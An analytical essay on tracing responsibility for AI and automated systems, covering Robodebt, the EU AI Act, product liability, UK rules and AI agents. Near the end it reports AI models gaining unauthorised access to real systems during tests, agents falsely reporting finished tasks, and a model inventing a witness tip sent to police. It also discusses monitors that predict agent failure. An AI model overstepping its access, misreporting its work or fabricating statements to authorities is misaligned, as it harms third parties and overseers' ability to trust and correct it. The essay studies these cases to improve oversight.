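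Disclosure works only if someone is in a position to act on it. Ilse Verdiesen, who studied accountability for autonomous weapons, argued that accounts of meaningful human control had paid too little attention to governance. Engineers ask whether an operator can control a machine, and the tracking condition widens this to the reasons of the people and organisations around it. Verdiesen's framework adds institutions that oversee the whole arrangement, so that control operates at three levels:

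- At the technical level, the machine has to respond properly to commands and to its surroundings.
- At the socio-technical level, people and machines have to work together in a way that reflects human reasons.
- At the governance level, an institution has to check what happens, discuss it with those responsible, and make them explain themselves.

Oversight can happen before, during or after a system's use. Verdiesen draws on the political theorist Robert Goodin, who holds that people responsible for an outcome must satisfy themselves that some process will bring it about, and check from time to time that the process still works. It is not enough that the outcome happens. A minister who says she was told a scheme was lawful has not met this standard if she never asked how anyone knew.

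Robodebt had many institutions at the governance level, including the Ombudsman, the tribunal, and the offices responsible for government legal services and information. The commission found that none of them had effectively hindered the scheme. The Ombudsman depended on the departments for information, and the tribunal could correct individual debts but not the rule behind them. The map should therefore record not only that an oversight body exists, but also what information it can demand, from whom, and whether it can stop the system.

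The commission proposed a legal duty for officials to assist the Ombudsman, and a body with power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, but promised only to consider the audit body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later reported that the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Carney thinks the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. A government that badly wants savings may still look for ways around the new rules.

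### Secrecy, security, gaming and cost

Governments often argue that ministers and officials speak more frankly when their papers are confidential. This argument has some merit, because lawyers who expected newspapers to print every opinion might put less in writing, leaving the next inquiry with even fewer records. But in 2014 the lawyers at Social Services did give frank advice, and confidentiality helped others to ignore it. Sending that advice to the Cabinet committee could have prevented much of the problem without publishing anything. The royal commission went further and recommended that calling something a Cabinet document should no longer be enough to keep it secret. BTW Media notes that the government did not accept this recommendation.

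Companies may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This is a bigger risk when they disclose how a system works than when they disclose who controls it, since a competitor could copy an algorithm but gains much less from learning which manager approved it. A company may still have good reasons to hide some relationships, such as a contract with a new supplier. It could disclose these to a regulator or auditor and tell the public only that they exist.

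Security can justify similar limits on disclosure. A public list of the employees who can shut down a power grid's control software would help anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten them. Publishing job titles instead of names removes some of the danger, and for the most sensitive systems, institutions might have to disclose even the titles only to an oversight body. But a blanket security exemption would be too broad because it would cover systems like the one in Fargo, where secrecy between two police departments contributed to the trouble.

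People may also game a system once they know how it works. If a welfare agency announces that it investigates differences of more than $1,000, some people will understate their earnings by $999. This is a good reason to keep certain thresholds secret, but it hardly applies to control roles, since knowing who chose the threshold doesn't help anyone stay below it. Naming the official who sets a rule does show companies whom to lobby, so the public record should also include meetings with that official.

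Finally, disclosure takes time. Comparing the cost of keeping good records with the $746 million that Australia had to refund would be unfair, because most systems would need records even though they will never cause a disaster. A fairer policy would require more disclosure where more is at stake. A city that uses software to plan the watering of its parks might need only a line in a register. One that uses it to demand money from people on benefits should answer all four questions, attach the legal advice for its overseers, and update the record whenever the rules change. Most of this information should already exist by the time someone approves such a system, and officials who can't say who chose its goal or who can stop it aren't ready to use it.

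## Do existing laws require such a map?

No major law on AI requires a full actor map, but several require parts of one. The EU's AI Act makes companies record who supplies a system, who uses it and what it is for. Product liability law settles who pays when a product injures someone. British banking rules come closest to requiring a map of control roles, but Parliament introduced them in response to a financial crisis, not AI.

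### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, gives organisations duties according to what they do with a system:

- A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.
- A model provider supplies a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that others can build into their systems.
- A deployer uses a system in its work.
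- An importer brings a foreign company's system onto the EU market.
- A distributor is any other business in the supply chain that makes the system available.

Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, policing and deciding who gets welfare benefits. In the hypothetical hospital example, the X-ray software would probably be high-risk. The company that sells it would probably be the provider, and the hospital would be the deployer.

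The provider must state the system's intended purpose, including the conditions for using it. It must design the system to log events automatically and to let people understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. It must also write an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of its managers and staff. This framework maps control roles only within the provider's own organisation, and the provider doesn't have to publish it.

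The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The hospital would have to ask whether four minutes per X-ray is enough for a radiologist to catch the software's mistakes. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe which groups it is likely to affect, how it might harm them, and how the people affected can complain. But this duty covers only the listed purposes, not regulated products, so the hospital would not have to assess its X-ray software in this way.

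The Act's strictest oversight rule covers systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the logs must identify them. If a similar rule had applied in Fargo, the logs would have named two people who confirmed the match that led to Angela Lipps's arrest. The rule might not have prevented the arrest, because two people can agree that two faces look alike without checking whether the suspect was in North Dakota. Under the Act, governments may also exempt the police where they consider the rule disproportionate.

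These duties leave out much of the hospital's map. The radiologist, the head of radiology, the managers and the ethics committee all belong to one deployer. An intended purpose such as "rank chest X-rays by the likelihood of cancer" would not show that management wanted to shorten the queue without hiring, or that the committee had a policy on bedside patients. The Act also does not require a record of who decided to buy the system and what advice they had received, which was the most important information missing in Robodebt. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the Act anyway, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. This excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, such as dividing an annual income by 26.

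Brännström and colleagues add that the line between provider and deployer is rarely clear in practice. One organisation may be both, and customers may adapt a system after delivery. They warn that assessing the two roles separately can create black boxes, because nobody looks at how the software and the customer's process work together.

### When a role passes to someone else

A deployer, importer, distributor or other party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it gives a system that isn't high-risk a new purpose that makes it so. Suppose the hospital sets up a general-purpose chatbot to decide which emergency patients see a doctor first. Emergency triage is one of the Act's listed purposes, so the hospital would become the provider and take on a provider's duties.

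The new provider would be badly placed to carry out its duties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* says that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, while users know their own plans but not the weaknesses. Companies often keep such knowledge to themselves for commercial reasons. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, tries to close this gap. The original provider must now give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing.

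However, the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That is defensible, since a company shouldn't have to support a use it has ruled out. But a hospital may go ahead anyway, and responsibility for the system would then rest with the party that knows least about it. With a single sentence ruling out such uses, the chatbot's maker could also remove the channel for warning the hospital.

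Suppliers of models and components must also make written agreements with the provider about the information and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. Each agreement covers only one link in the supply chain and doesn't require anyone to map the rest, so a company may still not know who is beyond its supplier's supplier. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes stable systems and clearly separate roles, and that these assumptions may work for many conventional systems but become "brittle" with AI agents.

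### What applies now

The amendments postponed most of the duties described above. The European Union explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance. This is the timetable as it now stands:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses; measures to improve staff's understanding of AI |
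| August 2, 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| August 2, 2026 | Duties to tell people about certain uses of AI, such as deepfakes |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed purposes, such as recruitment and welfare |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices |

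Cobalt, a law firm, notes that the delay did not affect the August 2026 transparency duties. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes an exception for companies whose systems were already generating images, sound or text before August, which had until December 2 to comply with the duty to mark such content.

The duties in the EU AI Act that would do most to create an actor map don't yet apply. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A welfare agency that buys a system in 2026 could use it for almost four years without the oversight and logging that the Act will eventually require.

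The Act also creates an EU-wide register. Providers must register high-risk systems for most of the listed purposes, and public bodies must register their use of them. The amendments postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. They don't expressly postpone registration, but it depends on the classification rules, so it can hardly take full effect before those rules apply.

Two features limit what the public will learn from the register. First, under *Article 49, EU AI Act* (2024), entries for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. In a European version of the Fargo case, the police chief in the next town could not have looked up his neighbours' facial recognition system. Second, companies that decide their system isn't high-risk although its purpose is on the list must still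 register it, but the July amendments removed the requirement to summarise their grounds. National authorities can ask to see the full assessment. The public will see that the company exempted itself and under which condition, but not why it thinks the condition applies.

The amendments strengthened enforcement in one respect, by letting the Commission's AI Office inspect certain companies' premises, copy their records, question their staff and fine them for misleading answers. Such powers could have helped Australia's Ombudsman, who had to rely on what the departments chose to tell him about Robodebt. But the Office's new powers mainly cover companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, including those that police forces supply.

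### Who pays for a defective product

From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to new products. The directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect, even if nobody was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that only the version it shipped matters.

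The directive gives victims good ways to find someone who must pay. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative. If she can't identify any of them, she can ask the distributor. The distributor then becomes liable unless, within a month, it names one of them or its own supplier. This gives every business in the chain a strong reason to know who sold it the product. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

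Suppose a defect in the hospital's software put a patient's X-ray at the back of the queue, and her cancer spread. She could sue the software company without finding the engineer who made the mistake. Once she had made a plausible case, the court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. Disclosure may uncover facts about control roles, but only those relevant to her claim. The company could also settle before disclosing anything, as Uber did with Elaine Herzberg's family.

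If the real fault was management's four-minute limit or the threshold set by the head of radiology, the directive would not help the patient, because it doesn't cover a hospital's decisions about how to use a product. She would need an ordinary negligence claim. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly injury, damage to private property and loss of data. Neither five months in jail nor a false welfare debt would qualify by itself.

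### A responsible company for every self-driving car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a car is on the road. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if a company accepts general responsibility for how it drives. This "authorised self-driving entity" must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. If nobody in the car is expected to take over driving, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Managers, as well as the company, can be criminally liable for withholding safety information from the authorities or giving them false information.

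The Act also protects the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, she generally can't be guilty of an offence because of the way it drives. This protection should keep her from becoming a "moral crumple zone" for the company. She must still have insurance, for example, and take over if the car gives her a proper warning. If she doesn't take over in time, she loses the protection.

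The Act would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, because it covers only cars the government has approved as able to drive themselves. The people who supervise experimental cars, who are the most vulnerable operators, are therefore no better protected than before. Drivers of cars like the Teslas in Florida also remain responsible for watching the road, although the Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself.

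Unusually, the Act also requires the government to publish a statement of values, in the form of safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers must consult road users, among others, and lay the statement before Parliament. A map could therefore record these principles as a distal reason, along with who chose them and which company must act on them. But the principles are about safety, so they would not settle what John's car should do when he wants to drive past an injured stranger. In 2025 the government said it expected the whole scheme to be in force in the second half of 2027.

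### The map that banks have to keep

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, an example of the problem of many hands. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 for banks and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

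Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. Banks, insurers and the largest other firms must also keep a "management responsibilities map", a single document showing how they divide responsibilities and who reports to whom. Every part of such a firm's business must have a senior manager with overall responsibility for it, and the map must leave no gaps. When a manager leaves, the firm must make sure her successor gets the necessary information. Rules like these would have made someone at Uber responsible for considering the slow braking and the removal of the second operator together.

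A regulator can punish a senior manager if:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. She was responsible for the part of the business where this happened.
3. She did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Parliament originally intended to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped this requirement before the regime began. The regulator can use the map to see whom to question, but it still has to prove that a manager did not act reasonably.

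One case shows how this can work with complex technology. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The bank had outsourced the work to a company in its parent group, and that company depended on subcontractors. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready and had its subcontractors under control. He was responsible for finding out whether the people he relied on were prepared, not for predicting the particular faults. The tracing condition requires something very similar of a commander or a hospital manager.

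Evidence that the regime changes behaviour is weaker. In the Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent of surveyed firms said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms may be reluctant to tell their regulator otherwise, and the evaluation did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. Regulators have fined few senior managers, which could mean that the rules deter misconduct or that cases are hard to prove.

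The regime already applies when financial firms use AI, but no senior role is dedicated to AI. Most respondents to the regulators' consultation on the subject opposed creating one. This seems right, because a separate head of AI might give the head of lending an excuse for not understanding the software that rejects loan applications. However, the regime's map covers the firm's own management but not the company that built the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* reports that a review for the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, has warned that delegating work to AI could make it harder to identify a responsible party.

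The map also leaves out customers and the values each manager is meant to serve. Firms give it to regulators without publishing it, although anyone can look up who holds a senior role. Copying the regime for AI companies or welfare agencies would therefore add the control roles that the AI Act mostly omits, but not the rest of an actor map.

### Voluntary frameworks and promises

Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents in January 2026 that asks organisations to divide responsibility among their own people and outside companies. These include the managers who set an agent's goals and limits, the teams that build and secure it, the staff who use it, and the companies that supply models and tools. The framework also recommends limiting what an agent can do and requiring human approval at important points. It comes closer to an actor map than the AI Act does, because it distinguishes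 between people within the organisation that uses the system. But it is voluntary, and it doesn't require anyone to publish how responsibility is divided.

In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding.

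*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

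These promises create control roles that some of the companies may not have had. Whether the roles matter depends on facts that the published list doesn't cover, such as whether the safety team can delay a release and whether the auditor may report to anyone outside the company. The auditors also have no date by which they must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

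International rules on autonomous weapons are vaguer still. In 2019 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which diplomats discuss these weapons, endorsed guiding principles. Under these, humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability can't pass to machines, and weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. The responsibility applies throughout a weapon's life. The principles reflect the importance of developers and buyers as well as commanders, but they don't require a state to record who these people are. States failed to agree on a treaty mandate in November 2026, and there is still no treaty that would add such a duty. Commanders remain bound by the existing laws of war, but a court trying to establish who had approved a weapon despite its limits would depend on whatever records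 the state had kept.

### The charge of "legal solutionism"

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting new liability rules to close responsibility gaps, a mistake they call "legal solutionism". We can know who must pay or whom the state should punish without knowing who is responsible or how to prevent the harm. A rule that compensates victims without proof of fault may make things worse if it draws attention away from the people who made the decisions. The clearest example is the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion that the most sophisticated robots might one day have their own legal status. If a robot owed the compensation and had an insurance fund to pay it, nobody in the company behind it would have to explain the harm.

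They also point out that liability law needs proof of harm, so it does little about risky behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. They compare the build-up of small faults to pollution. Suing each person for a tiny share of the damage would make little sense, but we can still criticise polluters and pass other laws to discourage pollution. A rich company may treat compensation as a cost of doing business, so public criticism and political pressure may sometimes work better.

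Lawyers have two good replies. The first is that much of the law applies before anyone is hurt. The AI Act requires oversight and documentation, and the Senior Managers Regime makes a bank assign responsibility for an activity before it goes wrong. In the regulatory systems that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* examines, firms must identify risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and correct them. These duties are much closer to active responsibility than to compensation.

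The other reply is that courts can examine the human decisions that came before the machine's actions. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026, which alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the allegation, which concerns what people at the company knew and chose to do.

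Lawyers disagree about how far this second reply applies, because negligence depends on what people could foresee. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. Blycha and colleagues answer that the kind of harm usually has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. AI agents have already exceeded their instructions in well-known incidents, so a company that deploys one knows that unpredictable behaviour is a risk and can't use it as a defence. The same point weakens Matthias's dilemma, because the elevator company could foresee errors of that kind. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own system for registering AI agents, but this argument doesn't depend on it.

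The charge of solutionism is therefore fair against rules that decide only who pays, but much weaker against rules that assign duties in advance. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also want better liability laws, alongside moral and public accountability and a professional culture in which engineers and managers take responsibility without waiting for a lawsuit. Laws can support such a culture by giving people clear roles, but a manager can sign a statement of responsibilities without caring about the people her decisions affect.

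### What each regime leaves unmapped

The entries below compare existing rules with an actor map that covers roles, reasons, values and channels. Several duties are not yet in force, and others are voluntary.

| Regime | What someone must record or settle | What it leaves unmapped |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies' roles, intended purpose, logs and human oversight; for some uses, the groups affected | Who chose to buy the system and on what advice; conflicts of values within the deployer; software that only follows written rules |
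| EU Product Liability Directive | Who must pay for a defective product | Decisions by users, buyers and regulators; harms such as wrongful arrest |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The company responsible for each self-driving car; public safety principles | Responsibilities during tests that rely on a safety driver; values other than safety |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business | Outside developers; customers; the values each manager should serve |
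| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Suggested division of responsibility within the organisation and among its suppliers | Any organisation that ignores it; what the public may see |
| White House accord | Promised safety teams, auditors and board committees | Who can delay a release; what auditors may disclose; customers and the public |
| UN principles on autonomous weapons | Human responsibility and a chain of command, in general terms | The names and reasons of those who designed, bought and approved the weapon |

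## Can responsibility stay traceable when AI agents act on their own?

Laws that give each company a role assume that someone can say what a system is for and who runs each part. AI agents make both harder to say, because an agent pursuing a goal may take dozens of small actions an hour with little human input, using a model from one company and tools from several others. Each company sees its own part, the person the agent works for sees mainly the results, and often nobody sees the whole chain.

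Tools that are safe separately can be harmful together. Suppose an agent has one tool that reads its user's calendar and another that posts a summary of her week on the office website. Either tool could pass a safety review, but together they might publish her appointment at a cancer clinic. Many tools would fail even a separate review. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which over 90 percent of the most popular add-ons on ClawHub, a marketplace for agents' skills, failed a security check.

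Organisations can also misunderstand who controls what. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An actor map would need a row for each organisation and an entry showing which one was supposed to check the connection.

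### The secretary that neglected students

The AI secretary that Baum and colleagues describe shows how a harm can build up without any single bad action. The head of a research group lets the agent sort her messages, draft replies and arrange meetings. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full diary, an unfamiliar name or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already taken the available times. Over a week, most of the people the agent turns away are students, whom she has a duty to supervise.

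For example, suppose 10 students and 40 other people each ask for a meeting in a week, and the agent declines any request made less than two days before the proposed meeting if the diary is full. If this rule applies to eight of the students' requests and eight of the others, the agent declines 80 percent of students and 20 percent of everyone else, even though the rule doesn't mention students.

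The agent responds to the group leader's proximal reasons, such as avoiding double bookings, but her commitment to her students cannot influence the diary. If she stopped caring about them, the agent would decline the same requests. The ethics committee in the hypothetical hospital had the same problem with its policy on bedside patients.

She could approve every reply herself, but then she would hardly need the agent. She could instead look at weekly totals, but "16 of 50 requests declined" would not show that students were losing out. She would have to break the total down by who was asking, and she would do that only if she already suspected a problem. By then some students might have gone weeks without supervision.

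### Writing down the reasons first

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. They draw on Sheridan's theory of how people supervise automated machinery, which divides the job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the results. As the machine does more, it becomes harder to monitor, so the other tasks matter more.

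A human secretary would know from training and experience that students matter to a research group, and her employer could ask whether she understood why. An employer can't rely on either with an AI agent, because talking to it may not change how it behaves later. The group leader therefore has to write down her reasons in what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, illustrated here with invented entries:

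| Content | What it settles | Entry for the secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Supervision comes before press interviews |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | It may decline meetings, but may not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group |
| Considerations | Values and commitments for cases the rules don't settle | Students often write late because they have only just got stuck |
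| Escalation triggers | When the agent must ask a human | It is about to decline a second student in one week |

The last entry is especially useful because it concerns a pattern. Under it, the group leader gets involved at the second refusal, when she can still find time for the student, and the agent handles everything else.

The agenda can't be a complete list of rules, because a new fact may cancel a reason that usually holds. The secretary may normally decline requests from journalists, for example, but not when the journalist is also an old collaborator. But the group leader doesn't have to start from nothing, because many entries come with her roles. Baum and colleagues also appeal to roles in their reply to Veluwenkamp.

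An agenda is useful only if it changes what the agent does. The developers can train the agent to respond to the agenda, build limits into how it chooses actions, or put barriers around it, such as a mail server that blocks certain attachments. The group leader can check whether these measures work by changing an entry in the agenda and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. An analyst applies the same test to each row of an actor map.

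### Specify, run, inspect

Baum and colleagues expect the first agenda to be incomplete. The group leader specifies it, perhaps testing a draft on simulated messages, and then the agent runs. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda for the next round. She might inspect its work every evening, look for patterns over months, and check again when her job changes.

She can learn about her own commitments by inspecting the agent's records. She may not think to write that students come first until she sees how many of them the agent has turned away. She may also find cases in which two of her reasons conflicted and the agent had to choose between them. The students can also object, provided that someone shows them the records and has to listen to their objections.

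This works only if she can read the records. A million machine-written justifications would be useless to her even if all of them were correct. She also can't rely on the agent's own reports. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which researchers attacked working agents to find their weaknesses, and some agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The group leader should therefore check the diary and sent mail as well as the agent's summary.

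When something goes wrong, the cycle helps to show who should explain it. There are four ways it can fail:

| Failure | What happened to the students | Who should explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The group leader never wrote that they came first | The group leader |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software reduced it to a list of student email addresses and missed those who wrote from private accounts | The supplier |
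| Compliance | The software stored the instruction correctly, but the agent declined the students anyway | The supplier |
| Inspection | The records showed the pattern, but she never looked | The group leader, or the supplier if the records were unreadable |

The hardest disputes will probably be about the first two rows. Suppose she wrote "give students reasonable priority" and the agent still declined most of them. The supplier could argue that the instruction was too vague, and she could reply that any competent secretary would have understood it. Baum and colleagues mention research by Kilov and colleagues that gives her some support. It found that language models did well on neatly presented moral problems but struggled when they had to pick out the morally relevant details from many others. Handling an inbox is much more like the second task. But a supplier who had published this weakness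 could reply that she should have written a clearer instruction.

"The supplier" may also be several companies. The model's developer, the maker of the calendar tool and the company that combined them could each blame the others for a failure of translation. Baum and colleagues' account, which has one person in charge, also omits systems in which several agents work together.

They also concede that an organisation might write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the reports without ever changing what its agents do. A regulator could check for this by asking what the last three inspections had changed. At least where the risks are high, they think organisations should wait to use an agent until it can meet the requirements.

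### Recording who caused what

Hu and colleagues address the case that Baum and colleagues set aside, where many parties contribute to one harm. They want developers to build agents that keep "explicit provenance", a record of how each outcome came about and whose work contributed to it. The record would include:

- a diagram, drawn before the agent runs, of the models, tools and parties involved and how they affect one another
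- every step the agent takes, including its outputs, its use of tools and its messages to other agents
- a list showing who developed, supplied or maintains each component
- what each party knew, or should have known, about possible harms before they happened

The last item uses an objective standard based on what a reasonably informed company in the same position would have foreseen, so a company can't escape responsibility by failing to test its product. The tracing condition similarly includes people who were "in a position to understand" a system, whether or not they did.

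The first calculation estimates how much each party contributed to the harm:

contribution = (probability of the harm given what happened) − (probability of the harm without the party's relevant decisions)

Each party's responsibility is then proportional to its contribution, or zero if it could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. Hu and colleagues admit that nobody can observe these probabilities directly, but think investigators could estimate them by replaying the agent's run with one thing changed.

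Suppose the secretary sends a confidential manuscript to a journalist. Investigators replay the episode 100 times in a copy of the system, and the manuscript leaks 80 times (these numbers are invented). They then undo one party's decision at a time.

| Party | Decision undone | Leaks in 100 replays | Contribution | Could it have foreseen the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the email tool | The tool attaches recent files automatically | 20 | 0.6 | Yes |
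| Group leader | Her agenda doesn't mention manuscripts | 50 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Model's developer | Its training made the model too eager to satisfy requests | 50 | 0.3 | No |

The developer drops out of the calculation, and the tool's maker must have twice the group leader's share. These two shares must add up to 1 with a third for institutions, such as regulators that could have set a standard and did not. But Hu and colleagues define the institutional share as whatever is left over, so their rules don't settle its size. The rules allow shares of 0.6 for the tool's maker, 0.3 for the group leader and 0.1 for institutions, but they also allow 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, which would make institutions mainly responsible instead of the tool's maker.

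### The responsibility table

Hu and colleagues then divide responsibility by party, harm and dimension in a three-way table they call a responsibility tensor. The dimensions are eight kinds of obligation, including law, morality, professional standards and regulation. People choose a weight for each dimension, and a party's total is the weighted average of its entries.

Here is the part of the table for the leaked manuscript, again with invented numbers and only two dimensions:

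| | Standards | Professionalism | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.25 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the email tool | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Group leader | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Left for institutions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the table matches the causal calculation. With the other weights, the tool's maker no longer has twice the group leader's share, so the two methods conflict, and Hu and colleagues don't explain which one to follow. They acknowledge that people have to fill in the entries, because no technical system can decide what a party's obligations were. They also expect people to disagree about the weights, and see it as an advantage that the disagreement would be in the open. It is an advantage, but it also means that the final number is a negotiated judgement rather than a measurement.

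Their experiments support a more modest use of the records. They built monitors that read the first part of an agent's run and estimate whether it will fail, and tested them on four sets of tasks. The trained monitors did much better than chance, and better than a language model not trained for this. On web-browsing tasks, one warning sign was a search that did not fit the task. It typically appeared a quarter of the way through the run, early enough for someone to step in.

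Hu and colleagues trace this warning sign to the developer of the agent's search skill, who they say should have limited what it looked for. The monitor can't establish this, because its results show only that bad searches often come before failures, and the experiment didn't replace the skill to see whether the failures went away. The model might instead have misread the task, or the user might have described it badly.

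### Are causal shares responsibility?

Even perfect causal measurements would be hard to apply to harms with several causes. Suppose that reversing either the Uber engineers' decision or the managers' would certainly have saved Elaine Herzberg. Each group's contribution would then be 1, but if the shares had to add up to 1, each group would get at most a half. That would mislead in the same way as the Florida jury's percentages.

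The opposite case, in which the email tool and the model each have a fault that would leak the manuscript by itself, is worse. Correcting only one fault would not prevent the leak, so each contribution is measured as zero. Hu and colleagues include a rule against evading responsibility, but it covers only parties whose contribution is above zero, so both companies would still escape responsibility. Investigators could avoid this by undoing the two decisions together, as an analyst does when two actors on a map share a reason.

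The result also depends on what investigators substitute for the group leader's decision. If they replace her agenda with a typical one, the manuscript may leak almost as often, because most people forget to mention manuscripts. If they replace it with an ideal one, the manuscript may never leak, and her calculated contribution rises. To choose between them, investigators need a view about how careful she should have been, which is part of what the calculation was meant to help decide.

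Causing a foreseeable harm isn't always a fault. The colleague who emailed the manuscript to the group leader made the leak possible, and everyone knows that emails can go astray. If she were on the list of parties, she would receive a causal share even though she did nothing wrong. Similarly, a hospital may foresee that an agent arranging urgent operations will make some mistakes and still be right to use it. Investigators can use causal shares to decide whom to question first, but they still need the answers to judge who was at fault.

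Keeping and checking the records would be expensive. Hu and colleagues reply that mistrust holds agents back more than paperwork does. But they would require tests of every combination of components that could operate together before an agent goes into use. An agent with 20 skills that can all be combined has more than a million combinations, so developers would have to limit which skills can work together or test only the most dangerous combinations.

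### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). One of the pages was on a police site that asks the public for information about murders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action by the company's models.

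Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the tip and describes the model's instructions. The model wrote as a witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page gave no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting "anything destructive", but not from submitting forms.

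An actor map of the case might begin like this:

| Question | Answer | What a full map would add |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the task? | Anthropic set the general task, and the model made up this one | Who approved tests on strangers' websites |
| Who gave the model access? | Anthropic connected it to the live internet and let it submit forms | Whether anyone considered forms that reach the police or emergency services |
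| Who monitored it? | Anthropic, which kept logs of the test | Whose job it was to read them, and how soon |
| Who answered for it? | Anthropic told the police and published a report | The person responsible for the test |

The map should also include the victim's relatives and the police, who ran the form and the filter that caught the tip. None of them agreed to take part in a test. Their interest in an honest investigation could influence the model only through its training or Anthropic's instructions.

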